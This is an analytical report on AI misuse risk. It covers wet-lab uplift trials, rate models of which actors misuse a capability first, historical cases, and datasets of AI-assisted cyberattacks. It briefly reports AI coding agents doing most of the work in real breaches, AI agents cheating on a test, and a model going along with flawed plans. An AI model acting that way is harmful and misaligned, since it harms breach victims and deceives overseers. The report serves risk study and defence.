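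Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). No single task showed a significant difference either. The closest to significance was a basic task at which 69% of the AI users and 55% of the others succeeded (P = 0.059).

This doesn't prove that the models were useless. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or considerably increased it, but a fivefold increase is very unlikely for those models and users. AI users also got further before they failed. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps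 that the researchers tracked, the share who completed the step was larger among AI users than among the other participants.

The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better on the only task with enough successes to check. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

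Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected much higher completion rates, predicting that 27% of the AI users and 12% of the others would complete the core tasks. According to METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti worked on the trial, several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk because of the result. They had overestimated both what novices could do with the internet alone and how much AI would add.

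The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But it was also harder, because they could not study at home or get help from other people, and could work only in four-hour sessions totaling 156 hours, far less time than a determined attacker could spend.

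### Was it the hands or the advice?

A common explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that this explanation lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, even without supervision, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They also think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. The Active Site trial supports them on the individual skills, since over half of the people without AI managed one of the basic tasks. It gives less support to the idea that weeks are enough for a whole project, since only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence.

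In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a different explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. Many participants had requested several options and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 AI users began the hands-on work with a plan that could succeed. The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly, so when only 12 completed the task, the hands-on work appeared to have stopped most of them. Those 12 are 41% of the 29 who began with a workable plan, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

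The models had often given bad advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift, which seems reasonable. The 41% figure probably overstates how well the average beginner would do at the bench, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful there. Even in that group, 17 of the 29 failed. Better advice would remove an obstacle that stopped about half of those who requested materials, but the bench work would remain an obstacle.

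AI already helps novices substantially when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Studies of written plans give intermediate figures. In a comparison of earlier trials, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4. The comparison also includes two laboratory trials, which had only eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of uplift and the other found a trend in favour of AI.

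AISI is more worried about laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models are better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. The first finding is compatible with Active Site's, since a few of its novices succeeded too. When someone with AI succeeds, that alone doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

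Evidence on the models of late 2026 consists mostly of developers' own judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic reached the same view of several earlier models, partly because it could no longer rule the danger out. Before releasing its model Beam, the developer Reflection ran a small trial to test whether Beam would help a novice plan such a project more than the open-weight Kimi K3 would. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but the trial can't rule out much. The report notes that the result is not statistically significant, that one outlier affected it and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

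Attacks would not rise in direct proportion to even a clear uplift in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey in which forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller multiple makes sense if a lack of laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles, and if some of the people who might cause an outbreak already have that skill.

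Those people are the least studied. In a planning exercise with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that teams of general biologists with PhDs did better overall than teams of specialists in the relevant field. Expert graders estimated that two people had produced 40 to 95 working days' worth of output in two days. Nobody checked whether the designs would work, and the model tended to go along with flawed plans. A laboratory trial with experts would be more informative, but METR expects it to be substantially harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at something new is hard to define. Trials are also slow. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while participants were still doing the lab work.

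## Why the first misuser is hard to predict

A state's hackers or weapons scientists are far more likely to succeed than a beginner with a downloaded model, but there are few such teams and they rarely have a reason to try. Most beginners would fail, as the laboratory trials suggest, and hardly any of them want to hurt anyone, but there are millions of them. Which group is most likely to misuse a new capability first depends on each group's size multiplied by the share who would try and their chance of success. A modest error in the least certain of these estimates can change which group appears most likely to be first.

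### A race between unequal groups

For each actor class, the expected number of successful misuses per year is

r = n × a × s

Here n is the number of actors able to try, a is their yearly propensity to try, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The inputs in this table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Actor class | Able to try (n) | Propensity per year (a) | Chance of success (s) | Successes per year (r) | Chance of coming first |
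|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State teams | 20 | 1% | 50% | 0.1 | 25% |
| Criminal groups | 2,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.2 | 50% |
| Individuals | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 0.1 | 25% |

If the rates are constant and the classes act independently, the chance that a class has had no success after t years is e^(−rt). Multiplying these chances together gives the chance that nobody has succeeded, e^(−Rt), where R is the sum of the rates. The expected wait for the first success is therefore 1/R, which is 2.5 years here. At any moment, each class's chance of succeeding next is proportional to its rate, so

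chance that a class comes first = r / R

Criminal groups are the best guess in this example, but that guess would be wrong half the time even if someone knew every input exactly, which nobody does in practice. The next table shows the effect of raising or lowering only the individuals' propensity by a factor of ten.

| Individuals' propensity per year | States first | Criminal groups first | Individuals first | Expected wait |
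|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 32% | 65% | 3% | 3.2 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 8% | 15% | 77% | 9 months |

Across the whole range of propensities, the expected wait for the first misuse changes about fourfold, while individuals go from very unlikely to be first to clearly the most likely. Someone who thought the three rows equally likely would give criminal groups a 43% chance of being first, individuals 35% and states 22%. The date of the first misuse is also uncertain, but uncertainty about propensity affects a forecast of who will be first more than a forecast of when it will happen.

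Publishing a model's weights changes n, the number of able actors. Suppose that a closed model's safeguards keep all individuals out, while states and criminal groups get in with stolen keys and false accounts. The total rate is then 0.3 a year. If a comparable open-weight model appears five months later, about as long as it took for exploit writing in 2026, there is a 12% chance that a state or criminal group has already succeeded. If none has, the number of able individuals jumps from zero to 10 million, and each group's chance of being first is its share in the first table. The months that states and criminal groups have already had don't improve their chances, because with constant rates a group that has waited is no closer to succeeding than it was at the beginning. On the day the closed model comes out, individuals therefore have a 22% chance of being first, or 68% with the higher propensity.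 If the weights stayed private for five years instead, these figures would be 6% and 17%.

After a real release, n would climb over months rather than jump overnight.

The first misuse to become public may come from yet another class of attacker, because some attackers are better at hiding what they do. If 20% of successful attacks by states become public, along with 50% of those by criminal groups and 90% of those by individuals, the states' chance of being first in the news falls from 25% to about 10%. The individuals' chance rises to 43%.

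### What anyone knows about propensity

Luca Righetti, who also worked on the Active Site trial, has tried to quantify one kind of misuse, in which individuals or very small groups engineer a virus to start an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, uses the same structure as above. It splits success into making the virus in a good laboratory, overcoming practical obstacles such as the police, and starting an outbreak that takes off. It counts an attempt if somebody puts in at least a month of effort.

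Righetti guesses that, among people able to do it, about 0.3 per million of those with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try each year, 0.03 per million of those with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 0.01 per million of those with neither. The worked example's propensity of 1 in 10 million, or 0.1 per million, is within this range, but the highest value in the second table is above it.

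The evidence behind these guesses is thin. One database records 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seem to have had a scientific or technical degree. A separate search found roughly two graduates who might plausibly have chosen an epidemic agent if they could have made one, which Righetti treats as two events in 30 years. Even if that count were complete, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the observed rate to 3.6 times as high, a thirtyfold range. Disagreement about which cases to include adds further uncertainty.

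The past may also be a poor guide to what people would want if the technology were easy to use. Righetti found serious arguments on both sides in interviews and reading. Most terrorists want attention for a cause more than the largest possible number of deaths, and al-Qaeda and ISIS steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. But a lone attacker has fewer allies to protect, some doomsday and anti-human ideologies welcome mass death, and a few people might choose a contagious weapon because nobody has used it before.

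In Righetti's main AI scenario, future models teach laboratory skills and help to plan an attack. The number of able people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because most of those who gain the ability belong to groups less inclined to attack. The 90% range for the 1% estimate is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, 0.1% rising to 0.6%. These estimates don't show whether an individual would act before a state or a larger group, because Righetti left out states and larger groups.

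*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post from the organisation SaferAI, describes nine models of hacking risk that multiply the number of actors, attempts per actor, the chance of success and the harm per success. They cover attackers ranging from hobbyists to the most important state operations. For one scenario, human experts took eight weeks to estimate how AI changes the inputs, at a cost of $10,000. SaferAI has not yet checked the models against real incidents and assumes defences stay the same while AI improves.

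It also treats the inputs as independent, which is doubtful for criminals. A gang chooses its attacks partly by how well they work, so a rise in s tends to raise a. If a better model doubles the chance of success and twice as many gangs then try, the rate goes up fourfold. A reader of the post made the related objection that the number of attacks may respond very non-linearly.

Groups also tend to attack more often as they grow and gain practice, as Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) found in a study of terrorist events worldwide from 1968 to 2008. This violates the assumption of constant rates, but it matters less for forecasting the first attack than the tenth.

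### When one exception is enough

The average member of a large group says little about what its most unusual member will do. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked this out for people who all mean well. Several agents can each take some action on their own, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each makes an independent estimate of the action's value to everybody, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value V* is negative, the chance that a given agent gets it wrong is

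p = 1 − F(−V*)

where F(x) is the chance that an agent's error is no larger than x. With N agents, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and each agent acts if its own estimate of that value is positive. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16% chance of acting by mistake. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty, even if none of them is reckless or biased. The agent who acts is the one who most overestimates the value, and outsiders can't tell beforehand who that will be.

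Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and all four kept it secret. Few people would have expected a political magazine to reveal it, but staff at an American one, *The Progressive*, worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was bad for democracy.

The unilateralist's curse describes the release of AI models better than it describes attacks, because it applies to actors who misjudge the common good, and attackers aren't trying to serve it. Several developers can now train a model that writes exploits, and any one of them can publish the weights. If publication does more harm than good, which Z.ai disputes, caution at most of these companies will not stop another from publishing. The paper's remedy is for each agent to require a larger expected benefit before acting, the more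 agents there are. In one example, where the action is as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold for expected benefit rises from 0 for one agent to 1 for four. This helps only if the other agents follow the same rule.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom drops the assumption that everyone means well. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world has first left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy that lasts more than a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes in secret, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the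 "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom separates the danger from many weak actors from that of a few powerful ones. A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the few actors who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, is enough to cause devastation. His example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors an incentive to cause mass destruction, as when a nuclear power believes it can win by striking first.

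In the rate model, a Type-1 danger comes from a large n, and a Type-2a danger comes from a large a. If one actor in a million is willing to cause a catastrophe, a handful of states with the means is not very alarming, but among 10 million individuals with the means, about ten would be willing. A government that wants to reduce Type-2a risk can try to change actors' incentives through treaties and deterrence. These do little to stop someone who acts out of delusion or, in one of Bostrom's examples, just to see what happens.

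Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much one use can destroy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

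### How the numbers trade off

John Sotos, a physician at the California National Guard, put this kind of danger into a formula in order to estimate how long technical civilisations last. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, supposes that E people, groups or states each control a means of ending civilisation, and that each uses it with probability P per year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is

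C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Half of all such civilisations are gone after about 0.7/(E × P) years, and the average lifetime is at most 1/(E × P) years. This is the rate model with a single class whose attempts always succeed. Sotos suggests extending the model by summing over several subpopulations, each with its own E and P, which gives the sum of rates used above.

The risk depends only on the product of E, the number of people, and P, each person's yearly propensity. Ten thousand people with a propensity of 1 in 10 million pose the same risk as a million people with a propensity of 1 in a billion. Either way, the median survival time is about 700 years, and the risk reaches 1% after ten years. Sotos puts E at two today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For the median to reach 1,000 years, each leader's yearly chance would have to stay below 0.035%. With a million people, each person's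 would have to stay below 1 in a billion, which Sotos doubts is possible given human nature.

To see how large E could become, Sotos searched a medical database for articles about genetic techniques. Those published between 2008 and 2015 had about 1.5 million different authors, of whom almost 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. If all 180,000 had the means and a propensity of 1 in 10 million, the median would be about 39 years. Assuming that they all have the means is deliberately harsh, because far fewer people engineer organisms, as Sotos acknowledges, and ending civilisation would take much more than the ability to publish on genetics.

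The formula gives skilled actors no advantage, because everyone counted in E succeeds. *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, includes skill in its model of a biological attack, which is a chain of N steps that must all succeed. An actor's chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, low for weak actors and high for powerful ones. The number of actors follows a power law, with very many weak actors and very few powerful ones.

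Suppose that a strong actor has a 90% chance at each step and a weak one has 10%. These figures are illustrative.

| Steps | Strong actor completes the chain | Weak actor completes the chain | Weak actors needed to match one strong actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 2 | 81% | 1% | 81 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.1% | 729 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.01% | 6,561 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.001% | 59,049 |

If weak actors outnumber strong ones by 10,000 to one and are equally inclined to try, a success is more likely to come from a weak actor when the chain has four steps and from a strong one when it has five. Sandberg and Nelson similarly expect a powerful perpetrator when there are many steps, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits who can succeed.

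When an AI system performs one step of an attack, the user no longer has to do it. In hacking, automating one or two more steps could quite suddenly change who is most likely to misuse AI first. In biology, this change may happen much more slowly because some of the steps are physical.

### Where specialists disagree

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Michael Montague (2023) of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues that a single step excludes almost everyone from the worst biological attacks. An attacker who wants a global catastrophe needs an agent that is both new and able to spread, and nobody can calculate from a design how a new organism will spread among people. Montague argues that finding out requires a large, slow and expensive programme, and rates this step as tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it.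 He thinks only a deliberate and highly resourced actor could do it, so he would put less effort into controlling access for large numbers of people and more into intelligence work to detect large programmes.

(Montague describes Sandberg and Nelson as having found that numerous small actors are the main danger. Their own abstract has it the other way round for long chains, so his conclusion is closer to theirs than he suggests.)

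The argument is strongest for new agents and weaker for a known disease that has already spread naturally. Montague discusses smallpox as the main exception and thinks existing vaccines and knowledge would make an outbreak manageable, but even a manageable outbreak could be a terrible first misuse.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks the actors differently, putting most of the risk of a catastrophe on individuals and groups outside government. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because it was technically hard, so the danger grows as the technology spreads. The post also attributes more than 80% of the risk from state weapons programmes to accidental or unauthorised releases. A state could therefore develop a weapon that one of its technicians is the first to release. The author admits that these judgements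 rest on "vibes and heuristics".

According to CTC Sentinel (2022), the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin is most worried about scientists with questionable motives, groups that act on behalf of hostile states, and people who experiment irresponsibly. None of these fits neatly into the categories of states, criminals and lone individuals. A forecaster who leaves out a type of actor in effect assumes it will never misuse the capability, which can be a worse error than misjudging how likely a listed type is to do so. For example, few lists of attackers drawn up before 2026 would have included AI agents trying to cheat on a test.

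Specialists disagree so much about biology that they can't all be right, and there have been too few attacks to tell who is. For older technologies, we at least know who acted in some cases.

### Seven earlier cases

In four of these cases, the actor was less powerful than many people would have expected: a student, a sect, an insider and a group of three young men. In the other three, a state was first.

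| Case | Who did it | What it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | A graduate student | Programming skill and a networked computer | Disruption of thousands of computers |
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo, a religious sect | Money, trained chemists and a chemical plant | A dozen deaths and over 1,000 injuries |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | An army scientist, according to the FBI | Expertise and access to a laboratory strain | Five deaths |
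| Mirai botnet, 2016 | Three men aged about 20 | Programming skill and many badly secured devices | Some of the largest attacks of their kind at the time |
| Chlorine at Ypres, 1915 | The German army | Thousands of gas cylinders, trained troops and the right wind | Mass casualties, with widely varying estimates of deaths |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | The United States | Fissile material and a vast industrial programme | The destruction of two cities |
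| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Widely attributed to the United States and Israel | Several unknown software flaws and detailed knowledge of one site | Damage to about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges |

Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He said he had not meant to do damage, but the program copied itself far more often than he had planned and brought machines to a halt. People worried about American computers at the time had good reason to think of the Soviet Union, since West German hackers had recently broken into military systems and sold what they found to the KGB. Others had abused the network before Morris, but he was the first to disrupt it on that scale, and he seems to have done so largely by mistake.

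The Mirai program took over internet-connected cameras and home routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. Its creators were three young men involved in a feud over servers for the computer game Minecraft, though some security experts had suspected a state. One of the three published the program's code at the end of September 2016. About three weeks later, other people used a version of it against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made services such as Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many users. Publishing the code, like publishing a model's weights, let people use a capability they had not built, and they caused more widely felt disruption than the creators had.

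Investigators also suspected the wrong people after the chemical and biological attacks. Aum Shinrikyo had already released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, and the police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. The anthrax letters arrived within weeks of the September 11 attacks and contained Islamist slogans, so suspicion fell on al-Qaeda and Iraq. The FBI then spent years investigating an innocent scientist. It eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins died before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the conclusion. Swiss life scientists consulted for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* cited the letters as the only large-scale misuse of research up to then. If the FBI was right, the first person known to have misused research on that scale was an insider.

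Aum is a less clear example of a weak actor, because the sect was rich and employed trained chemists. A report from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies quotes a description of the Tokyo attack as the "first major sub-state use" of a weapon of mass destruction, but Iraq had used nerve agents, including sarin, in war a decade before. Aum's money also didn't guarantee success. Righetti notes that the sect's attempts to make and spray botulinum toxin failed, possibly because its equipment was not sterile.

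Among the cases where a state was the first misuser, chlorine is the most instructive because it was an ordinary industrial chemical that many companies made and used. If availability were all that mattered, almost anyone could have carried out the first mass poisoning. But an attack also requires enough of the ingredient and a way to deliver it, and these can be hard to obtain even when the ingredient is common. Gas disperses in the open air, so the German army needed well over a hundred tonnes of chlorine, soldiers to carry the cylinders to the front, and weeks of waiting for the wind.

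An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. The Soviet Union built one within four years of the United States, with help from spies. Bostrom writes that without them it would have taken a year or two longer. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, the basic idea of the bomb was widely known, but the material was still scarce. Only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no private group was believed ever to have had one.

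Stuxnet shows that software doesn't always favour small actors. The program had to reach machines with no direct internet connection, change the speed of a particular kind of centrifuge and hide the change from the operators. Its builders needed intelligence about the plant and probably a copy of the equipment to test the program on. Morris and the creators of Mirai didn't care which machines they reached, so a program that worked on some of them was enough, and it copied itself without further work.

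The number of difficult steps explains much of the pattern, as in Sandberg and Nelson's model, and the need to hit a particular target explains some of the rest. An attack that uses an AI model to write exploits for whatever systems it finds is closer to Mirai, while an attack that uses the same model to disable one particular power station is closer to Stuxnet.

Motive also affects who misuses a capability first. Germany used chlorine and the United States used the atomic bomb during world wars, when a state's propensity to use a new weapon is far higher than the 1% a year in the worked example. A forecast made in peacetime can therefore be out of date within weeks if war breaks out.

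In these seven cases, weak actors came first with some technologies but not others, and people were sometimes wrong about who came first even after the event, when they had evidence. The cases were picked to cover both outcomes, so they can't show how often weak actors come first.

### The first misuse need not be the worst

One could accept all of this and still think it matters little who goes first. The first misuser may be a student who crashes some computers, even though a state quietly preparing to shut down a power grid is the greater danger.

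*Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* found that the severity of terrorist attacks follows a power law with an exponent close to two. This means that attacks at least ten times as severe are about a tenth as common, so most attacks are small and a few huge ones account for much of the harm. If the first misuse of a technology is a random draw from such a distribution, it is unlikely to be one of the huge ones. For example, the first of 100 attacks would have a 1% chance of being the worst. In *Toxic Terror*, Tucker judges that the sarin used in the Tokyo attack probably killed fewer people than a conventional bomb would have.

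Adding harm to the worked example strengthens the objection. Suppose that a success by a state does 100 times as much damage as one by a criminal group or an individual. States then account for 97% of the expected harm, although they have only a 25% chance of coming first. If the individuals' propensity is ten times higher, states come first only 8% of the time but still account for 89% of the expected harm. The factor-of-ten uncertainty therefore affects the forecast of who comes first far more than the forecast of who does the most damage, which hardly changes.

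Some specialists think this is already distorting priorities. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson. They write that AI companies focus too much on a lone attacker with a virus, which leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Their view is consistent with Nelson's earlier model with Sandberg, which pointed to powerful actors wherever the chain is long.

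However, the 100-fold difference in harm is an assumption, and it holds only where damage depends on the attacker's resources. It is reasonable for chlorine, because more gas means more casualties, and for a cyberattack that requires months of work inside a particular network. It fails for anything that spreads by itself. Morris had one computer account and affected machines across the United States. An individual who released a contagious pathogen could do as much harm as a state that released the same one. The harm per success would then be equal for all classes, and predicting who does the most damage would be as uncertain as predicting who comes first.

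The first misuse can also change what follows. After Tokyo, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, many experts thought that Aum had broken a taboo and that other terrorists would soon follow, while others expected no such change. The second view has been closer to the truth, since no group has matched Aum's nerve agent attack in the thirty years since. Mirai, however, had imitators within weeks. They could get its code for free, whereas anyone who wanted to copy Aum had to make the poison. A first misuse of a downloadable AI model would probably be easy to copy, like Mirai, at least where the whole attack takes place on computers.

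The first misuser is therefore hardest to predict when a capability involves few difficult steps, needs no scarce material and can be used by many people. Writing exploits for poorly defended targets now fits that description fairly well. For a new pathogen or an attack on one heavily protected site, a state or a trained insider is still the better guess, though AI could change this by removing steps. When the first misuser is hard to predict, it matters which term in the rate a defence lowers. The threat of retaliation lowers the propensity of states and perhaps of large gangs, but does little about a student who makes a mistake. Fixing the flaw an exploit depends on lowers the chance of success for all of them.

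## Who has misused AI so far

If the first misuser of a capability is hard to predict, the record of AI misuse should contain some surprises. In November 2026, the security writer Miessler (2026) introduced a public dataset of attacks, *AI Hacking Incidents*, in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*. As of November 17, the dataset listed 289 attacks since January 2023 in which the attacker used AI or credibly appears to have used it.

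### Counting published attacks

Each of the 289 attacks in the dataset has a grade for how strong the evidence is that the attacker used AI. For the 146 graded "confirmed", the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator has stated that the attacker used AI, with evidence such as recovered prompts. For the 110 graded "strong", a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces, such as code that a language model seems to have written. For the 33 graded "suspected", the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own boast.

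| Year | Published attacks | Attacks that AI ran at least partly by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

AI ran the whole attack in only 25 cases. In 197 of the 289, it just assisted a person.

The yearly totals rise both when attackers use AI more and when people report it more, and the dataset doesn't distinguish between the two. Only 57 of the attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers, and Miessler writes that he has definitely missed some attacks and got others wrong. The growing share of AI-run attacks is better evidence of a real change, since extra reporting alone would not raise it. But publishers may find an attack more newsworthy when AI ran it, so the true share in 2026 could be well below 45%.

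The dataset's overview doesn't sort attackers into states, criminals and individuals, but the titles of the early entries allow a rough count. All five attacks from 2023 involved a faked face or voice. Of the 27 from 2024, ten involved groups or workers that researchers link to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, ten more involved faked faces or voices, and most of the other seven look like ordinary cybercrime. Five of the ten state-linked entries come from a single announcement in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI jointly named five such groups, so a provider's decision to publish can strongly affect the count.

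Miessler also tracks 154 free scaffolds for running attacks with AI. Published reports tie 14 of them to real attacks by 26 groups, and tie seven to confirmed breaches. Anyone can download these scaffolds, but more than 90% have no documented criminal use so far.

### The accounts that Anthropic banned

A list of published attacks misses most people who prepared an attack but didn't carry it out. An AI provider can see some of them because they ask its model for help. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. They chose accounts with enough known activity to match to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

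Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

- up to 35 points for the threat, which covers the user's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection;
- up to 35 points for how much the model could help with the requested harm, and how far the user's interface allowed automation;
- up to 30 points for the actual or potential impact.

Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score rather than multiplying them, so that someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still scores high. The score measures how much concern a case deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

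The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better models may have too. The second part of the score depends on what the model can do, so the same people making the same requests could have scored higher in the second half.

Technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of an account's risk score. When Guru and colleagues took skill out of the score and compared it with what remained, the correlation was 0.28, which means skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. If both measures followed a bell curve, 59% of the more skilled half of accounts would be in the riskier half, compared with 50% of accounts picked at random. The number of different techniques a user tried was an equally weak predictor.

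The correlation is probably stronger than measured. Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and tool use, and an expert who gives short orders can look like a beginner. Any such errors weaken the measured correlation, and the selection of accounts may weaken it further. If an account attracts attention when its user is either very skilled or doing something very harmful, the unskilled users in the sample will mostly be harmful ones, even if unskilled users in general are not.

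The study also can't be used to identify future attackers among Anthropic's customers, because it has no comparison group of harmless users. It doesn't report whether the accounts belonged to states, criminals or individuals. It does give a reason not to dismiss someone just because they seem unskilled. The best marker of high risk was using AI to move around inside a network the attacker had already entered. The 54 users who did this scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for everyone in the study. But this marker appears only once an attack is well under way, so it does little to help predict who will start one.

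### A spy agency's methods in other hands

One attacker in the study, the suspected Chinese state-backed group whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, scored 100. According to Bloomberg's *Why Are Cyberattacks on the Rise?* (2026), the group attacked about 30 targets worldwide and succeeded in a small number of cases. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) records that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Guru and colleagues report that the victims included government and critical infrastructure organisations, and that people set the strategy and directed the final data theft.

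Others were less impressed. According to one headline collected by the AI Incident Database, the campaign "still required a ton of human work". This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because the 10% to 20% of the work left to humans can include the most important decisions. In August 2025, before it reported the state group's campaign, Anthropic had described a single criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

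The clearest case of misuse by an amateur became public in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes over 1,000 recorded sessions in which one person directed copies of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that he had taken from other people. OALABS researchers who analysed the records believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa. His instructions were often vague, and the agents supplied most of the technical knowledge. Claude flagged only nine policy violations and Codex one.

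An amateur hacker used Claude and OpenAI agents to breach at least 14 companies, but the records don't show that he made any money. Kashif (2026) reports in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* that he tried and failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name. AI seems to have given him the skills to break in, but not the caution or criminal contacts of a professional.

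In February 2025 Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 over break-ins at the phone company Rakuten Mobile, and later that year they arrested a 17-year-old over a breach at Kaikatsu Frontier, which runs internet cafés. The suspects in both cases had reportedly used AI to help write their programs. *AI Hacking Incidents* includes both breaches but grades the role of AI as only suspected. Teenagers were breaking into companies long before chatbots existed, so these cases are weak evidence that AI creates new kinds of attackers.

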